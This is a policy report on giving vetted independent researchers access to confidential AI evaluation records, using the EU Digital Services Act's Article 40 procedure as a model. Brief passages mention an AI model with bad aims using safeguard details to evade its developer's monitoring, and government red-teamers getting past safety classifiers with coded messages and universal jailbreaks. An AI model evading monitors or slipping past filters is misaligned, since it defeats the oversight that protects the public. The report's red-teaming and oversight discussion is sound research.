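# Giving vetted researchers access to confidential AI assessment data: the Digital Services Act as a model

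## What AI safety records are kept confidential, and who can read them now

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and keep most of the test records confidential. Regulators see some of the records, and the public usually sees a summary. Some researchers and civil society groups propose that a public authority approve independent researchers, each for a stated project, to read the full records under confidentiality terms. Their model is Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), under which approved researchers can get internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines.

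Assessment data means evaluation results, transcripts, test methods, risk reports, and the full versions of documents that developers file with regulators. Developers are firms that build the most capable general-purpose models and must assess their risks.

### What a safety test leaves behind

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with grave harm, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack. In an invented example, a developer builds 40 imitation company networks, hides a file deep inside each, and tells its new model to fetch the files, with five attempts per network. Testers run the exercise once with the safeguards off, to learn what the model can do, and once with them on, to learn what an ordinary customer could get it to do. The model fetches the file from 18 of the 40 networks with the safeguards off and from 2 with them on. Security professionals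 with the same tools and a day to spend fetch it from 25.

Those three numbers are the scores, and they are the smallest part of the record. The record also contains 400 transcripts, one for each attempt, with every command the model typed and every reply it got. The methods include the networks, the instructions, the scoring rule and the techniques testers used to get the best performance out of the model (known as elicitation). The judgements cover whether 2 networks out of 40 is low enough to release the model, what went wrong in those two cases, and who in the company disagreed.

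A score means little without the rest of the test record. If the testers had allowed one attempt per network instead of five, the score might have been 9 rather than 18, and the model would have looked half as dangerous. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation, whether its conclusions hold outside the test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

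### Three versions of one record

Developers keep the full safety records. How much they must disclose depends on the law, and the EU requires the most. Developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, and signatories must write a "model report" on each model's risks and safeguards for the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute republishes online as the *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the report to include all evaluation results that bear on the model's systemic risks (in the AI Act, large-scale harms linked to the most capable models). The report must also describe the tasks, the scoring and how the model's capabilities were elicited, compare the scores with human performance where applicable, and justify in detail the decision that the risks are acceptable.

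The chapter requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can ask for more. In the invented case, it would start with five of the 400 transcripts, and very probably also those from the two networks where the safeguards failed. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a developer acting in good faith may send an interim version then and the full report up to 15 business days later.

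Signatories publish a much less detailed summary of the model report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or expose sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

| Part of the invented record | Developer's full file | AI Office's copy | Public summary (likely) |
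|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 18, 2 and 25 out of 40, with results for every attempt | All relevant results | Rounded figures, or a phrase such as "moderate capability" |
| Transcripts | All 400 | Five at random, plus any that bear materially on the risk; more on request | None, or a short excerpt |
| Methods | The networks, code, instructions and scoring rule | A description of each | A paragraph |
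| Decision to release | Drafts, internal objections, final memo | A detailed justification, with safety margins | The conclusion |

Even long public documents contain only what the developer chose to include. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) counted 122 pages in the document Anthropic published with its Opus and Sonnet models, 36 of them on evaluations of the most serious risks.

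In the United States, by contrast, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models used inside the company. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows the same pattern but has developers send the confidential summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws set the threshold for "catastrophic" at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

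California's regulator therefore receives a very different copy from the one the EU's regulator receives. A California developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 does not require the developer to file that text with the state. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's original RAISE Act would have gone further by letting the state's attorney general read the unredacted safety protocol, but legislators rewrote the act to match California's more closely.

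### The reasons for secrecy

Both state laws allow redactions to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security, and to comply with other laws. These grounds reflect several different concerns, which apply to different parts of the file.

Trade secrets are mostly in the methods and the background facts about the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of how a company divides its computing power between internal and public models. A competitor could use this information to infer the company's research strategy, or to learn of a new training run well before the release. Details of where a company uses AI in its own research could also reveal a proprietary way of working.

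Developers keep details of their safeguards confidential for security reasons. A document that explains how a filter detects malicious requests can also help someone get past it. Charnock and colleagues raise the less familiar concern that an AI model with bad aims could use the same information to evade its developer's monitoring.

An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. In AI safety records, the hazard lies in the transcripts and the test tasks. If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, the transcript shows how to do it, even if it mentions no safeguard or business secret.

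These records can include personal data. In the invented case, the security professionals' individual study results are personal data. Internal reviews contain staff names. If testers took any prompts from real customers' conversations, the file also contains data about those customers.

Companies also want to avoid embarrassment, a motive for confidentiality that neither statute lists. Charnock and colleagues include public and regulatory scrutiny among developers' concerns. They concede that summaries and confidential channels cannot fully remove this concern, because a regulator or outside reviewer may still dislike what it finds.

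### Who reads the full record

Outside the company, the AI Office probably has the broadest standing right to see these records. Besides the model report, signatories of the code must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years and give them to the office on request.

Government testing institutes also get considerable access, though often to systems they can test rather than documents. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave non-public versions of their classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content, to the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Government testers found ways around these filters, including coded messages that went undetected and "universal jailbreaks", single techniques that unlock many kinds of forbidden answer. The companies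 then used the findings to strengthen the filters.

Developers also let reviewers of their choice read some confidential records. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has read internal Anthropic material by agreement. Brundage and colleagues find that this kind of access usually rests on a one-off contract whose terms are rarely public, and that the developer can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what is published. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes an Illinois law, signed on 6 July 2026, that requires leading developers to submit their safety frameworks to annual independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date of the audit requirement as 1 January 2028. The auditors will check whether a company followed its own framework, which is a narrower task than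 that of researchers free to ask questions the company had not considered.

None of these arrangements gives access to independent academics or civil society researchers. A university biologist who doubts a developer's claim about biological risk can read the public summary and test the released product. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessment relies on this kind of public material. She can ask the company for more, but neither the EU code nor the two state laws give her a right to apply for the confidential records. A public-records request for the confidential state filings would also fail, because both states exempt them.

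### Documents, the model and usage logs

People who call for "access" to AI companies may mean any of several kinds of access, and a scheme that grants one may not provide the others.

Access to documents means reading the developer's written records, including test results, test transcripts and the reasoning behind a release. Researchers can use them to check the company's work. In the invented case, a researcher reading the transcripts could find that the imitation network had crashed in six of the model's 22 failures, so those six were not fair tests. Excluding them would raise the score from 45 per cent to 53 per cent (18 out of 34). Researchers could not discover the crashes by experimenting with the finished product.

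Access to the model means being able to run new tests on it. Anyone with a subscription can do this to a limited extent, but the released product has its safeguards on, and the versions that matter most to testers are often unreleased or lack safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes broader access. Anthropic gave the UK institute an early snapshot of a model, and says it doesn't store outside evaluators' prompts or the model's answers. This protects the testers' independence but doesn't give them access to the developer's own tests.

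Usage logs record what users ask a deployed model and what it answers. They provide evidence on questions that neither test files nor test accounts can settle, such as how often people try to misuse the model or what happens when someone in distress confides in it. They also contain a lot of personal data. A log can look just like an evaluation transcript, but any person typing in an evaluation is a tester who knows that others will read the transcript.

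The EU model report is a document in this sense. The code requires it to describe how people have used the model and how the developer expects them to use it, but does not require the logs themselves. The proposals for vetted access to assessment data also mainly concern documents. This matters for the comparison with the DSA because much of the data social media researchers want from platforms is closer to usage logs.

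### Company-held and government-held data

Only the developer has all 400 transcripts, so a law giving an academic access to them would have to bind the developer. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act does this for online platforms. The company holds the data and must provide them to an approved researcher when a national authority orders it to.

If a researcher wants the model report instead, nobody needs to order the company to release it, because the AI Office already has a copy. But the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act cover information that signatories send to the office, so lawmakers or the Commission would have to decide whether the office may show the report to an outsider, and on what terms. Getting records from the company and getting them from the AI Office require different legal powers, and the developer would have different grounds for objecting to each.

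The model report and the file behind it provide different evidence. The developer chose the report's wording, so a researcher who reads only the report can judge whether the regulator had good reason to be satisfied, but she needs the file to tell whether the report is a fair account of the tests. A developer that expected academics to read the unredacted report it gives the government would also have a reason to write it more guardedly, or not to sign the EU code, which is voluntary.

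Under California's SB 53, most of the evidence behind safety assessments stays with the companies, so a researcher access scheme there would depend largely on them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify their claims. But the state receives no fuller assessment of the danger a released model poses to the outside world than the one on the developer's website. A researcher allowed to read every assessment in the state's files would still have to ask the company for the transcripts.

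## How Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers internal platform data

Article 40 applies to very large online platforms and search engines, meaning services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as such. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) counts about 25 of them, including social networks, shopping sites and pornography sites, and notes that ChatGPT was recently added as a search engine.

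These companies must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. In the DSA, a systemic risk is a society-wide harm linked to a large service, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections, public health, fundamental rights or the wellbeing of children. Researchers can get internal data only to study these risks in the EU or to judge whether a platform's remedies for them work.

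Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises the DSA. The coordinator in the country where a platform has its main EU establishment makes the final decision on access to that platform's data, and is known in the law as the "coordinator of establishment". According to a policy paper by the Weizenbaum Institute, a German internet research centre, most of the platforms are in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, does much of the work.

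### Internal data and public data

Article 40 of the DSA, as published by the Council of the EU, begins with regulators' access to platform data. The Commission and the coordinator of establishment can demand any data they need to check compliance, but may use the data only for that. They can also require a platform to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. Researchers have two separate routes to data, one in paragraph 4 and one in paragraph 12.

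| | Internal data, Article 40(4) | Public data, Article 40(12) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Data the platform holds, including data no outsider can see | Data visible on the service, in real time where technically possible |
| Who qualifies | Researchers at a research organisation who meet every vetting condition | Researchers, including those at non-profits, who meet the conditions on independence, funding, security and necessity |
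| Where to apply | A Digital Services Coordinator, through a central portal | The platform |
| Who decides | The coordinator of establishment | The platform |
| Permitted purpose | Studying systemic risks and assessing the platform's remedies | Studying systemic risks |

Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (2025) describes the internal route as slow and careful, and the public route as open to a wider range of researchers, who may also scrape the data themselves. Most platforms provide public data through a research API, an interface that lets a researcher's software request data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) finds that platforms decide which formats, account types and older records to treat as public.

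A coordinator can't apply for public data on a researcher's behalf. If a platform turns a researcher down, the researcher can complain to a coordinator or the Commission, but according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), the Commission looks for systematic breaches and gives no opinion on single cases. For internal data, an authority examines each case and issues a binding demand. Proposals for AI borrow this part of the law.

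### The vetting conditions

Article 40(8) sets the conditions for becoming a vetted researcher, and the coordinator must grant the status to anyone who shows that they meet all of them. The status covers only the project in the application. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), known as the delegated act, sets out what applicants have to show. It took effect on 29 October 2025.

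Every member of the team must be affiliated with a research organisation, which EU copyright law defines to include universities and research institutes. An employment contract is enough to prove affiliation. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, accepts in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that some civil society groups may qualify if they conduct scientific research with the primary goal of supporting a public interest mission. A journalist or company researcher without such an affiliation would have to use the public route. None of the conditions requires the organisation to be in the EU, and the delegated act has rules for sending personal data abroad.

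Researchers must also be independent from commercial interests. The delegated act requires each of them to declare interests relevant to the specific project, which is narrower than the wording of Article 40(8). Coimisiún na Meán warns that disclosing a commercial interest isn't enough to satisfy this condition. Funding is a separate condition, which researchers meet by disclosing who funds the project, how much they provide, for how long, and whether they have already awarded the money.

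The team must be able to keep the data secure and confidential, and must describe how it will do so. It can support this description with a letter from the university confirming that the university has the right facilities. The team must also commit to publishing its results free of charge within a "reasonable period" after the research ends. Neither the DSA nor the delegated act specifies how long that period is.

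The remaining conditions concern the research itself. It must serve the purposes in Article 40(4), and the data and the length of access must be necessary for the research and proportionate to it. An applicant must describe the format and scope of the data and, where possible, their specific attributes. An applicant who could get the same data elsewhere must explain why that source is inadequate, for instance because it is unreliable.

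The necessity condition is difficult for outsiders. *The Great Data Standoff* describes the resulting deadlock, in which researchers must request specific data but cannot know what data a platform processes. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), a paper on coordinated political messaging, warns that researchers refused broad access on privacy or confidentiality grounds may never learn enough to write a precise request.

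The delegated act tries to break the deadlock by requiring each platform to publish a catalogue of the data it holds that researchers could request, including how the data are structured and the platform's suggested terms of access. The catalogue should cover in particular the risks that the platform has identified in its own risk assessments, and the platform must update it regularly. The coordinator must consider the suggested terms but isn't bound by them. Researchers may also request data outside the catalogue, so leaving out a sensitive dataset doesn't exempt it, but only a researcher who already suspects that the dataset exists will think to ask for it.

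### An application from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, four researchers at a university in Lisbon want to know whether a video platform with its EU headquarters in Dublin showed more dieting videos to teenage girls after it redesigned its feed. Before the launch, the platform ran an A/B test in which a random half of a sample of users got the new feed and the rest kept the old one. The researchers want the test results by age and sex, the viewing histories of 20,000 accounts in the test, and the log of changes to the ranking rules.

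The team first checks whether public data would be enough, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells researchers to do. It wouldn't be, because public posts don't show what the platform recommended to whom. The team then creates accounts on the Commission's data access portal and writes the application in English, since the Irish regulator reads only English and Irish. To study a second platform, the team would have to file a second application.

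An applicant in Portugal can file with the Portuguese coordinator or directly with the Irish one, Coimisiún na Meán, which encourages EU researchers to start with the coordinator in their own country because it expects many applications. The Portuguese coordinator makes an initial assessment and forwards it to the Irish coordinator, which must take due account of it but makes its own decision.

The table follows the application through the longest dispute the rules provide for. It leaves out public holidays, which would make some dates a few days later.

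| Date | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The team submits its application on the portal | None |
| 24 May | The Irish coordinator sends the platform a reasoned request, or tells the team why it can't | 80 working days from submission |
| 8 June | The platform asks for an amendment | 15 days from receipt |
| 23 June | The coordinator decides on the amendment | 15 days |
| 30 June | The platform asks for mediation | 5 working days from the decision |
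| 28 July | The two sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days from the request |
| 21 September | Mediation ends | At most 40 working days |
| 1 October | The team gets access | The date the coordinator has set |
| 31 March 2028 | Access ends | The date the coordinator has set |
| Autumn 2028 | The team publishes its results, free to read | A "reasonable period" after the research |

The deadline of 80 working days is firmer than what researchers had before, but the coordinator can take longer in "duly justified cases" if it explains the delay and sets a new date. The delegated act's examples are transfers of data abroad and possible risks to the EU's security. The 80 days start when the team submits the application to either coordinator, so the initial assessment in Lisbon leaves the coordinator in Dublin less time.

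The reasoned request is a binding demand that the platform give the researchers the data. It must contain the dates on which access begins and ends, the terms of access, and a summary of the research topic and the data. The coordinator also publishes an overview of the request on the portal, where other researchers can see what kind of request has succeeded. It doesn't publish rejected applications, so researchers can't learn as much from those.

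If the platform had raised no objection, the team could have had its data in June. A platform that uses every step can delay access by about four months, and it pays the whole cost of the mediation.

### How a platform can object

Under Article 40(5), a platform can ask the coordinator to amend the request only if it doesn't have access to the data, or if giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. The platform must explain its reason and propose either another way of providing the data or other data that would be "appropriate and sufficient" for the research.

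A platform might lack access because the data don't exist or because encryption prevents it from reading them. The coordinator checks whether the explanation is valid and whether the obstacle is permanent. For a claim about confidentiality or security, the coordinator has to consider whether the platform has substantiated the vulnerability, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how much the request's existing terms reduce the risk.

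In the invented case, the platform agrees to give the team the viewing histories. It objects to sharing the change log, which contains the exact weights in its ranking formula, and the detailed test results, which mention features it hasn't launched. It offers a table of average viewing times for all users instead.

The Irish coordinator finds the table useless for a study of teenage girls. But it accepts that a competitor could profit from the weights, and that the team only needs to know which rules changed and when. It therefore lets the platform mask the numbers in the log and the names of unlaunched features. It also moves all the material into a secure computer system that the researchers can't copy files from. The researchers still get every result they need.

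A platform that disagrees with the coordinator's decision can ask for mediation. The coordinator doesn't have to take part, and the mediator's proposals don't bind it. The coordinator can invite the researchers to join, but they have no right to take part. If the two sides reach no agreement, the coordinator's last decision stands. The delegated act has no clause on whether the platform must provide the data during mediation. But it treats the decision as the basis for "further steps" once mediation has failed, which suggests that the researchers will usually have to wait until mediation ends.

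Either side can go to court before, during or after the mediation. Coimisiún na Meán notes that the two laws give platforms no express right to appeal against a reasoned request or to refuse access. A platform that wants a court to stop a request would therefore need another legal basis.

Trade secrets therefore give platforms only limited grounds for withholding data. In the recitals, the explanatory part at the front of the act, the European Commission writes that commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing access, but can justify changing how the platform provides it, for example with stricter security. Recitals guide the reading of a law without being binding, but the binding articles are consistent with this one. A platform that says a file contains a trade secret must also show that sharing it would create a significant vulnerability, and propose an alternative.

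A company can still keep some trade secrets from researchers. The coordinator must consider trade secrets when it sets the terms, and it may accept other data as a substitute. If the researchers can answer their question without the secret part, they will probably not see it. The decision would be harder if the secret were itself the subject of the research, such as the ranking weights in a study of how the formula treats teenagers. No substitute would then be sufficient, and the coordinator would have to decide whether any secure system is good enough.

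### The terms of access

The coordinator sets the terms of access case by case. For less sensitive data, the platform can send researchers files over an encrypted connection to store themselves. For more sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where researchers can analyse data but not freely copy them out. The coordinator also considers plans for destroying the data, the team's training, and any non-disclosure agreement that the researchers and the platform propose.

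The operator of a secure environment must document that it limits the risk of unauthorised reading or copying, gives each researcher a unique login that opens only the approved data, and provides enough computing power for the project. It must also keep logs of who did what. The operator can be an outside firm or the platform itself. A platform that runs the environment would hold a detailed record of how the researchers studying it worked. The delegated act has no separate rule on what else the platform may do with those logs.

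The operator's duties don't expressly include an output check, a review of results before they leave the system. But a ban on unauthorised copying is hard to enforce without one, so a coordinator would have good reason to require it in the terms. It would matter a great deal who does the checking, because a platform that could delay a damaging chart by calling it confidential would regain much of the control that Article 40 takes from it.

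A platform can add few conditions beyond those in the reasoned request. It may not impose its own rules on storage, deletion or standard analysis tools if these could hinder the research, and for personal data, it may not add any conditions. It must also give researchers whatever they need to understand the data, such as codebooks and descriptions of the system's architecture. If one of those documents would expose a serious weakness in the service, the platform must tell the coordinator and, where possible, offer a different document.

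According to Coimisiún na Meán, the researchers also may not show the data to colleagues outside the application or to the reviewers of their paper, and they may not reuse the data in another project. Adding a team member or getting more time requires a new application. A journal's reviewers must therefore judge the Lisbon paper without seeing the data behind it. Another team could try to repeat the analysis, using the published overview to decide what to request, but it would have to go through the whole procedure itself.

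If the coordinator investigates and finds that a researcher no longer meets the conditions, it must end the access. It can start an investigation on information from anyone, including the platform, but must let the researcher respond before it decides. Article 40 provides no other sanction for a researcher who leaks data. Any other penalty depends on data protection law, the researcher's employer and any non-disclosure agreement.

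### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground for any use of personal data. In the recitals of the delegated act, the Commission treats Article 40(4) as a legal obligation on the platform, which is a valid ground under the GDPR, and extends this to sensitive categories such as health data. This prevents platforms from arguing that they have no legal ground for giving researchers data such as viewing histories.

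The researchers need their own legal ground for using the data, normally a task in the public interest or a legitimate interest. They must also show they have assessed the risks to the people the data describes. The Lisbon team wants minors' viewing histories, so it would very likely need a data protection impact assessment, the formal risk study the GDPR requires for high-risk uses. If any of the data will leave the EU, the reasoned request must mention the need for a lawful transfer mechanism.

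The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* offer little further guidance on researcher access because they have no section on Article 40. The Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the final version on 17 September 2026. The guidelines do cover the risk assessments behind much of the data that researchers want. According to the guidelines, a platform that identifies a systemic risk will probably also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment.

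The delegated act allows a coordinator to consult the data protection authority about an application. In its guidelines, the EDPB goes further and holds that regulators must consult each other when one of them has to judge conduct under the other's law. On that view, the Irish coordinator should consult the data protection authority if it has to decide whether the Lisbon team's plan satisfies the GDPR. The consultation will take up some of the coordinator's 80 working days.

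### What counts as "data"

The procedure sets precise deadlines but is vague about what researchers can obtain. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", apart from the GDPR's definition of personal data. A "floating signifier" is a term from political theory for a word whose meaning rival groups compete to fix. According to Annabell, platforms use the gap to limit "data" to predefined, anonymous, numerical datasets.

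The evidence comes from two sets of documents. One consists of ten company submissions, covering 15 of the 25 services then designated, to the Commission's late 2024 consultation on the draft delegated act. Booking.com and Amazon argued that "data" should mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. These positions conflict, and applying both would leave researchers very little to request. Meta argued that no company should have to create new data to answer a request.

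The final text best supports Meta's position. The Commission says that a platform can validly request an amendment if, for example, the data doesn't exist. The Lisbon team can therefore ask for the results of the platform's A/B test, but it can't make the platform run another one with a better sample of teenagers.

Platforms began publishing their data catalogues in November 2025. Annabell found that Meta and Google mostly linked to existing datasets and interfaces, while TikTok, Amazon and Temu published tables of mostly numerical measures. Zalando offered the widest range, including A/B tests and documentation on content moderation. Shein's entries were worded so vaguely that they might allow access to more data than the company intended. A company's first catalogue shows how it would like the law to be read, but the catalogues aren't binding, so researchers can request data they don't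 list.

The official texts support a broader meaning. The recitals' examples of data researchers can request include individual users' viewing histories, data on how a platform personalises recommendations, advertising prices, records of moderated content, logs of changes to moderation systems, and the results of tests on new features before launch. The Commission adds that the list may change over time. Coimisiún na Meán, which will decide most cases, says that "any type of data may be requested" if the application meets the vetting conditions.

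Several researchers want to secure the wider reading of "data". Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026), in *Seeing in the dark*, argue that the term should include data about how a platform's systems work as well as about its users. *Puppets or partners?* proposes a mandatory minimum list, so that the scope of access depends less on what each platform or coordinator thinks. However, platforms could start to treat such a list as the most they have to provide.

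### Could a researcher get the unredacted risk assessment?

The DSA also distinguishes between public and complete reports. Under Article 42, each platform must publish the results of its risk assessment, its remedies and its yearly independent audit report within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove passages that would reveal confidential information, weaken the security of its service, undermine public security or harm its users. It sends the complete reports to the Commission and the coordinator, with its reasons for each removal.

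Neither the DSA nor the delegated act directly states whether a vetted researcher can request the complete version. A platform's lawyer would first argue that the DSA names regulators as the recipients of the complete reports and, on request, of the documents behind a risk assessment and explanations of how a platform tests its algorithms. The legislators created the category of vetted researchers in Article 40, yet left them out of all three provisions. The lawyer could add that a risk assessment is a written argument, not a dataset, and that none of the Commission's examples looks much like a risk assessment.

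The researcher's lawyer would reply that those provisions cover what regulators receive for supervision, while Article 40(4) gives researchers a separate right with its own safeguards. The power to redact applies to the published reports, and giving a researcher confidential access isn't publication. Researchers can also request confidential documents, because the rules on amendment requests would make no sense otherwise. One of the two purposes of vetted access is to assess whether a platform's remedies are adequate, which is hard to do without the platform's own analysis of them.

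I think the researcher has the stronger argument on the wording, but she would still have to prove that she needs the missing passage without knowing what is in it.

Platforms give their reasons for redacting information only to the regulators. California's SB 53 is more helpful to outsiders because it requires AI developers to describe their redactions publicly.

Internal test results are a much easier request. The Commission's examples include "the results of A/B tests", so the Lisbon team can cite an example that matches its request. Change logs and technical descriptions are also fairly safe requests, either as data or as the documentation a platform must supply to make the data intelligible.

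The dispute is more likely to be about internal papers in which staff interpret a test or argue over whether to launch. The Weizenbaum Institute reads Article 40(4) as covering "internal documentation", but the Commission's list doesn't mention it. A careful applicant would therefore ask for the measurements behind a redacted passage before asking for the passage itself. She could then check the platform's published conclusion against those measurements, but she wouldn't learn how staff had interpreted them.

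A platform can redact passages from a published report under Article 42 to protect public security, but it can't request an amendment under Article 40(5) for that reason. The only security ground in Article 40(5) is the security of the platform's own service. The coordinator would therefore have to handle the public security risk itself, by setting strict terms of access or finding that the team can't keep the material safe. The delegated act allows it extra time to consider risks to the EU's security, but Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* questions whether coordinators have sufficient means to reject an application because of such risks.

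## What happened in the first year of vetted access

The European Commission opened its data access portal on 28 October 2025, the day before the delegated act took effect. By 19 May 2026, researchers had filed 49 applications with coordinators across the EU, according to the Commission's notice *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most applicants wanted data from social media platforms, and their subjects included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. At the roundtable, coordinators and platforms prepared for the first requests.

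None of them had received any data. Brandstätter (2026) reported this on 20 May in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, written for the regulatory news service MLex. Her source, Victor Alamercery, who handles DSA cases at the Commission, said the process was improving as guidance and peer support developed.

Four months later, coordinators had still not approved any applications for internal data, according to Bruns's notes on a talk that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, gave at a conference in Hamburg on 16 September. The notes also include the remark that "few researchers have successfully applied", but that seems to refer to Article 40 as a whole, including the public route.

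Coordinators normally have 80 working days to decide. For someone who applied on 19 May, that period would have ended in the second week of September, so it had run out for all 49 applications by the time Weller spoke. The coordinators must have refused them, extended the deadline or sent them back for more work, unless the researchers withdrew. Outsiders can't tell how many applications fall into each group, because coordinators publish only the requests they grant.

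The Irish law firm Matheson wrote some time after February 2026 that Coimisiún na Meán had not yet issued a reasoned request. The firm said it had seen a report of one refusal.

### One refusal, condition by condition

The best account of a refusal is *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026), written by two of the applicants. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted to know how paid political content on TikTok had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which hidden influencer marketing seemed to have helped some candidates.

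Some of the data the team requested, such as posts under certain hashtags, was public in principle but hard to get because of faults in TikTok's research API. The rest was internal data on how often people reshared posts outside the platform and which posts users had reported, along with the company's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. The team applied through the Dutch coordinator on the day the portal opened. The Irish coordinator refused the request on 19 February 2026, close to the 80-day limit, because the team failed five of the seven conditions.

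| Condition | Result | The problem, as the team describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Failed | The supporting documents were not in a language the Irish authority accepts |
| Independence from commercial interests | Failed | Too little explanation |
| Disclosure of funding | Apparently passed | |
| Security and confidentiality | Failed | Too little proof |
| Necessity of the data and the time frames | Failed | Too little justification |
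| Research into systemic risk | Apparently passed | |
| Free publication of results | Failed | Too little on what the team would publish, given data protection |

All three applicants work full time at universities, so they failed on affiliation only because of paperwork. The failures on security and necessity are more revealing. The team's security and data management plans were insufficient even though the team had written them to the standard that had won its members research grants.

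Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They had treated the application like a grant proposal, but they were asking an authority for a binding order that a company could challenge in court. They had also expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but the Dutch assessment was only an opinion, and the whole procedure took place under Irish law. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, security officers and data protection officer from the beginning, and to think of the university as the real applicant.

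The team had little official help. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported that the Irish regulator published its guidance for applicants on 20 February, one day after the refusal. The team admits that it applied too early, partly to test the procedure. Other early applicants also lacked guidance, which probably contributed to some of the first year's failures.

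Language was already a problem for applicants before the delegated act existed. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* describes 27 test requests that researchers made across all the member states in 2024. One authority declared requests in a foreign language inadmissible under its country's procedural law. The researchers obtained no meaningful data and blamed the authorities for repeated delays.

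### AlgorithmWatch's request to Google

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, also applied in the first week. Its application concerned Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* argues that people who read a summary no longer visit the newspapers and other sites that produce the information, and that these sites may lose the income they depend on. AlgorithmWatch asked for figures on how many people still visit a website after a search, and how many stay on Google and read the overview.

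Article 40(4) was supposed to work from 17 February 2024, and AlgorithmWatch filed a request that day about the use of chatbots before the European Parliament elections. But there was no working procedure without the delegated act, which didn't take effect for another 20 months.

AlgorithmWatch sent the new request to the German coordinator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Because Google has its EU headquarters in Dublin, Coimisiún na Meán makes the final decision. The group's article and press release describe a request for data. If Weller was right that coordinators had approved nothing by mid-September 2026, AlgorithmWatch had no vetted access to Google's data by then.

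AlgorithmWatch's application comes closest to the AI case. *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA* (Ferrari, 2025) reported that Google had submitted a risk assessment of AI Overviews to the Commission before launching them in the EU. Outsiders knew that Google claimed to have assessed the risks, but not what it had found. Oliver Marsh, head of tech research at AlgorithmWatch, said companies had continually asked the group to trust that their data on risks were good, and "now we may actually see that data ourselves". AlgorithmWatch asked for traffic figures, which it could use to test one of the main risks itself, and did not mention requesting the assessment.

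Google's search overviews changed while AlgorithmWatch was studying them. In September 2025, the group searched for information about the German government and got several overviews that still named Olaf Scholz as chancellor. A few weeks later, political searches produced overviews less often. The group couldn't tell whether Google was responding to a complaint that AlgorithmWatch and other organisations had sent to the German coordinator. Researchers who must wait a year for data on a product like this need records from the period they are studying, and have to know to ask for them.

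### What researchers had expected

Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) gives some indication of demand before the portal opened. Between March and May 2025, the regulator sent an online questionnaire through research networks, asked recipients to pass it on, and received 116 responses. Of the respondents, 82 per cent worked at universities or other academic institutions and 12 per cent at non-governmental organisations. About three quarters worked in the EU, and 28 per cent in Ireland.

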